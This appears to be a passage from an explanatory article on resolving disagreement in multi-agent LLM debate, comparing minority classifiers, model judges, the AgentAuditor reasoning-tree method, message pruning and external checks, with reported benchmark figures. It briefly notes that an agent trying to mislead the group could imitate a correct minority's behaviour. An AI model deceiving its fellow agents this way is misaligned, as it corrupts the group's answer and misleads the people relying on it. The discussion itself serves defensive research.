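A developer who wanted to use the method on a new subject would need debates with known answers, both to train the classifier and to set the threshold. The results give some reason to expect trouble without them, because the classifier separated right minorities from wrong ones very well on GSM8K but only a little better than chance on WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. An arithmetic error found by a minority is easy to see in the debate, whereas both sides of a dispute about common sense may have reasonable arguments.

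Larger groups are also untested. Five agents can split four to one, three to two or in more complicated ways, and the same signs may mean different things in each case.

Six of the nine wrong reversals followed debates in which a mistaken minority behaved much like a correct one, by keeping its position, seeming confident, or bringing in arguments that looked independent. GPT-4o-mini was the minority in six of the nine, and its prompt told it to act as a rigorous auditor and resist conformity, which may explain some of its persistence. An agent trying to mislead the group could imitate the behaviour of a correct minority too.

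### The judge that made results worse

Another method is to ask a stronger model to settle the dispute. He, Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full debates and had it decide each split vote. It reversed 164 votes, 70 correctly and 94 incorrectly, and lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

They blame blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating agents, which is plausible. GPT-4o still had some skill as a judge, since its reversals were right 42.7% of the time and random reversals would have been right 25.5% of the time. But where one side is right, a reversal has to be right more than half the time to help, so GPT-4o reversed votes too often.

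Another of their tests supports this reading. They gave a program only the difference between GPT-4o's scores for the two sides' reasoning, and let it reverse a vote when the difference was large enough. It made seven right reversals and three wrong ones. Given all eight GPT-4o measures, the same kind of classifier made 17 right reversals and seven wrong ones. The same model's opinions therefore helped a little when the program acted only on the clearest cases. The comparison with the judge favours the program, since the program had tuned thresholds and the judge had none.

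These eight measures bring back the language model whose errors Minority Sentinel was supposed to avoid, but the method doesn't depend heavily on them. Without them, it made 32 right reversals and seven wrong ones, for a gain of 1.43 points. Without the ten measures of how the agents argued, the wrong reversals rose from nine to 15.

### Auditing the point where arguments divide

A judge that reads several complete solutions has to find the disagreement before it can settle it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a program called AgentAuditor that finds it first:

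1. The program cuts each agent's solution into short steps. It merges steps that have nearly the same meaning, so the solutions form a tree that forks wherever they start to differ.
2. At each fork, a language model called the auditor gets the steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch. It checks facts, logic, assumptions and whether the steps respect the question.
3. The program follows the auditor's choice to the next fork, until it reaches an answer. It can also keep a second branch in case the first choice was wrong.

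In one example, agents must work out how many pizzas six friends need if each eats six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so the answer is 36/12 + 24/8 = 6. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together, so it can't convert them into pizzas correctly. Another counts Kate, the host, as a seventh eater. The auditor rejects each mistake at the fork where it appears and keeps the remaining agent's answer.

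Yang and colleagues also train the auditor on forks where one branch leads to the known correct answer and the other to a wrong one. They balance the examples so that siding with the more popular branch doesn't help the auditor choose correctly.

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65.4% of cases where a minority had it, and kept 97.3% of the right majority answers. An ordinary model judge recovered 6.7% and kept 89.6%. At these rates, AgentAuditor gains more right answers than it loses if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The ordinary judge would need about three correct minorities for every two correct majorities, which would be very unusual.

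Part of this difference comes from training. On MuSiQue, where agents must combine facts from several passages, voting among three agents scored 29.8%, an ordinary judge 30.5%, the untrained auditor 32.3%, and the trained auditor 34.2%. So showing the judge where the solutions diverge seems to help even without training.

The trained auditor still made many bad choices. When it changed the vote's answer on MuSiQue, the new answer was right only 25.8% of the time. The published figures imply that about 11% of its changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and about 63% replaced one wrong answer with another. It still improved accuracy overall because most of the answers it replaced were wrong. Some of these questions had three different answers, so there was no majority to overrule.

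No method of choosing among the agents' answers can help when all of them are wrong. They were all wrong in 83% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

Most of the results come from three agents running models with at most 8 billion parameters. The average gain over voting in the main tests was about 3 points, but it was only 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored above 92%. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on questions from the same fields as the tests, so it is unclear how well the trained version handles a new subject.

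An auditor can also miss a persuasive mistake. If every agent makes the same wrong assumption before the first fork, there is nothing to compare. If a false claim looks reasonable and the auditor doesn't know the fact, examining the reasoning more closely won't reveal the error. Yang and colleagues warn that the careful procedure could even make people trust a wrong result more.

### Changing what the agents read

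The methods so far choose an answer after the agents have finished. Estornell and Liu instead change the messages between rounds, to stop a repeated mistake from drowning out everything else. They combine three interventions:

- **Diversity pruning** keeps a fixed number of responses that differ most from each other. If ten of 11 agents agree and the program keeps five responses, the dissenter may face four opponents instead of ten.
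- **Quality pruning** keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question.
- **Misconception refutation** asks a model to list the errors in a response, refute them and make a corrected version with as few changes as possible.

Each intervention has been proven to help, but the proofs rely on knowing the ideas behind each response. In practice, the program compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A response's closeness to the question measures its relevance, and a wrong answer can be fully relevant. Diversity pruning also keeps a mistaken dissenter's response as readily as a correct one's.

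With six copies of GPT-3.5 and ten rounds, accuracy rose from 74% under ordinary debate to 79% with the interventions on MMLU, and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 33% to 48% with six copies of Llama-3 8B but fell from 19% to 18% with six of Mistral 7B. Estornell and Liu point out that embeddings are poor at telling calculations apart, so the arithmetic gains may come more from the corrections than from the pruning.

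These are old models, and some of the interventions did harm when used alone. But the method has two practical advantages over Minority Sentinel. It doesn't need a training set of debates with known answers, and its diversity pruning is meant for large groups. In a test with 11 responses, pruning made agents less likely to repeat the majority's answer, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, since the majority is usually right.

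### Choosing an answer or blending them

A varied group is more likely to contain a good answer, but it may also contain more bad ones. Whether the variety helps depends on how well someone can choose, which Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, calls the selection bottleneck. Let $M$ be the average quality of a team's answers and $O$ the average quality of its best answer. A selector with skill $s$, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one, gets

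$$Q=sO+(1-s)M.$$

If the best single model has quality $B$, the team beats it only when

$$s>\frac{B-M}{O-M}.$$

Suppose the team's answers average 74 points, its best answer averages 90, and the best single model averages 80. The selector then needs a skill above 6/16, or 0.375, to beat the single model. With a weaker selector, the single model would be the better choice. The straight-line formula is an assumption, and measuring $s$ requires some way to tell which answers are good.

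Maryanskyy tested this on 42 open-ended tasks in coding, ethics, summarising and other areas. The main team had Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges compared each team's final answer with an answer from Opus alone, so a score of 0.5 means no preference.

| Team and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges pick one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
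| Mixed team, agents vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed team, one model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus, judges pick one answer | 0.512 | 0.500 |

The original judges had also picked the winning answers in the first and last rows, so they were partly grading their own choices. When independent judges graded the answers, the mixed team's advantage shrank by nearly two-thirds, but most of the ranking stayed the same.

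Blending answers did worst with both sets of judges, which fits what happened when Pappu and colleagues' teams compromised with an expert. A blend can lose whatever made the best answer different, so a group that hopes to benefit from a correct dissenter should keep the answers separate until it has chosen one.

The experiment gives weaker support for using models as judges of the truth. Nobody checked whether the preferred answers were correct, and many of the tasks, such as writing a poetry cycle, have no correct answer. A judge that favors clear, confident writing could get a high win rate here and still choose a persuasive dissenter's wrong answer. The original judges also agreed about the mixed team's chosen answers only slightly more than chance would predict.

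### Checks outside the group

Running a program, checking a proof or opening a record can give the group evidence that none of the agents had. If four agents say a function handles an empty list and one says it crashes, the group can run it on an empty list. The result doesn't depend on how many agents took each side or how well they argued, so an outside check is the best protection against a persuasive but wrong dissenter or majority.

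The group should check both answers if it can. In the earlier four-to-one split, a dissenter was still only 44% likely to be right after passing a check that accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. But if exactly one of the two answers is right and the group checks both, there is a 90% chance that only the right one will pass, which settles the dispute. Otherwise both pass, and the odds are the same as before the checks.

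What a check can settle depends on the claim:

- **Running code** can show that a program fails on a particular input. Passing a set of tests doesn't show that it works on every input, and an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding.
- **Checking a proof** is more conclusive if the proof is in a formal language, because a program can verify every step. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original question. Agents also have to find a proof before they can check it.
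- **Consulting a source** can settle a date or a price, provided the source is accurate and current.

Some disputes can't be checked this way before the group has to decide. For example, nobody can look up next year's election result. Testing a forecast later adds to the agents' track records but comes too late for the decision. Other disputes depend on values, such as whether a small gain in speed is worth a small loss of privacy, and experiments and records can inform these but not settle them.

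A check may also take more effort than it is worth, or be unsafe. An agent shouldn't run a command on a live database to find out whether it deletes the database, though it could try the command on a copy.

Agents can run programs in much the same way in any new field that uses them, but someone still has to decide what result would show that a program is correct. In a field without good tests or reliable records, the agents have to fall back on judging each other's arguments.
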